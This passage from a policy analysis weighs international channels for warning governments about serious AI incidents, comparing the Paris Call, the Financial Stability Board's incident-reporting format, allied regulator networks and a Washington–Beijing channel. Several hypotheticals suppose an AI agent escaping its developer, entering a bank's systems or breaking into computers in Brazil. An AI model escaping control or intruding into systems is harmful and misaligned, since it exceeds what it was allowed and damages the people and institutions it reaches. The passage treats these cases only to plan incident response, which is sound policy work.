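On 9 November 2026, a wider group of six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada but not the United States or China, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

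The Paris Call includes companies, which the bilateral channel does not. OpenAI and Anthropic could warn France or Canada without waiting for Washington, unless American law stopped them. But the Call would not help with an accident at a Chinese developer, and signatories have no obligation to warn countries outside the group. Its promises are also so vague that it would be hard to tell when a company had broken one.

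The Financial Stability Board has the opposite strengths, since both the United States and China belong to it. The US Treasury, which leads the dialogue with China, is also a member. In an August 2026 letter to the G20's finance ministers, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that the most advanced AI could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks and undermine confidence in markets. He asked authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

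Bailey's call shows that a network that includes both rivals can at least identify the problem. The board has no authority over AI developers, and said only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its most useful contribution may be the common format it published in 2025 for financial firms to report cyber and other operational incidents to their supervisors. If a stray AI agent got into a bank's systems, supervisors in New York and Shanghai could describe the incident in the same terms, and the Washington–Beijing channel could use the same format. The banks would be reporting as victims, so their supervisors would have less reason to hide the incident than a developer's home agency would.

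A network confined to allies could share much more detail, including test results, the names of models and descriptions of flaws. Its members already exchange intelligence, as the United States did when it told Britain about the weaknesses in internet cryptography. But Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach any faster for being an ally.

### Whether to bring rivals in early

An AI agent that escapes in California may end up in Ningbo, where a network of allied regulators has no contacts. Only Chinese officials can order a Chinese developer to shut a system down. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert mechanism does not require strategic trust, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) similarly argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The American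 and Soviet navies reached the Incidents at Sea Agreement during the Vietnam War.

Early membership also lets both sides practise before an emergency and agree on terms before each has built its own. If the allies spend five years developing definitions and test methods without China, Chinese regulators may by then have their own and be reluctant to give them up. The secrets will also probably become harder to share as armed forces depend more on AI.

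But a member of any group tends to share only what it would tell the member it trusts least. If China joined, Britain and the United States might keep their most useful findings out of the network. Deciding by consensus would give each rival a veto, as FATF found when Ukraine asked it to blacklist Russia. The United States could use its veto just as easily as China, given Trump's view of global rules. Disputes over Taiwan or chips could interrupt the work, and a channel that carries only harmless news might falsely reassure officials.

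The history of finance partly supports those who would wait. The Basel Committee's founders worked together for more than three decades before China joined in 2009, and China then adopted their rules more faithfully than the European Union did. But Chinese banks wanted a place in a financial system that Western countries had already built. AI has no comparable system to join, and a Chinese developer can reach most of the world's users by putting a model online.

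Most of the objections apply to sharing secrets and voting on rules, and few apply to having a duty officer send a list of infected addresses. The United States could therefore keep detailed exchanges among allies and still give Beijing the short alert described above. The allied network and the bilateral channel should use the same definitions and form so that warnings can pass between them without delay. Otherwise a third country could be left out of both. If an American AI agent broke into computers in Brazil, which belongs to neither the institute network nor the Washington–Beijing channel, someone would still have to be responsible for telling Brazil.
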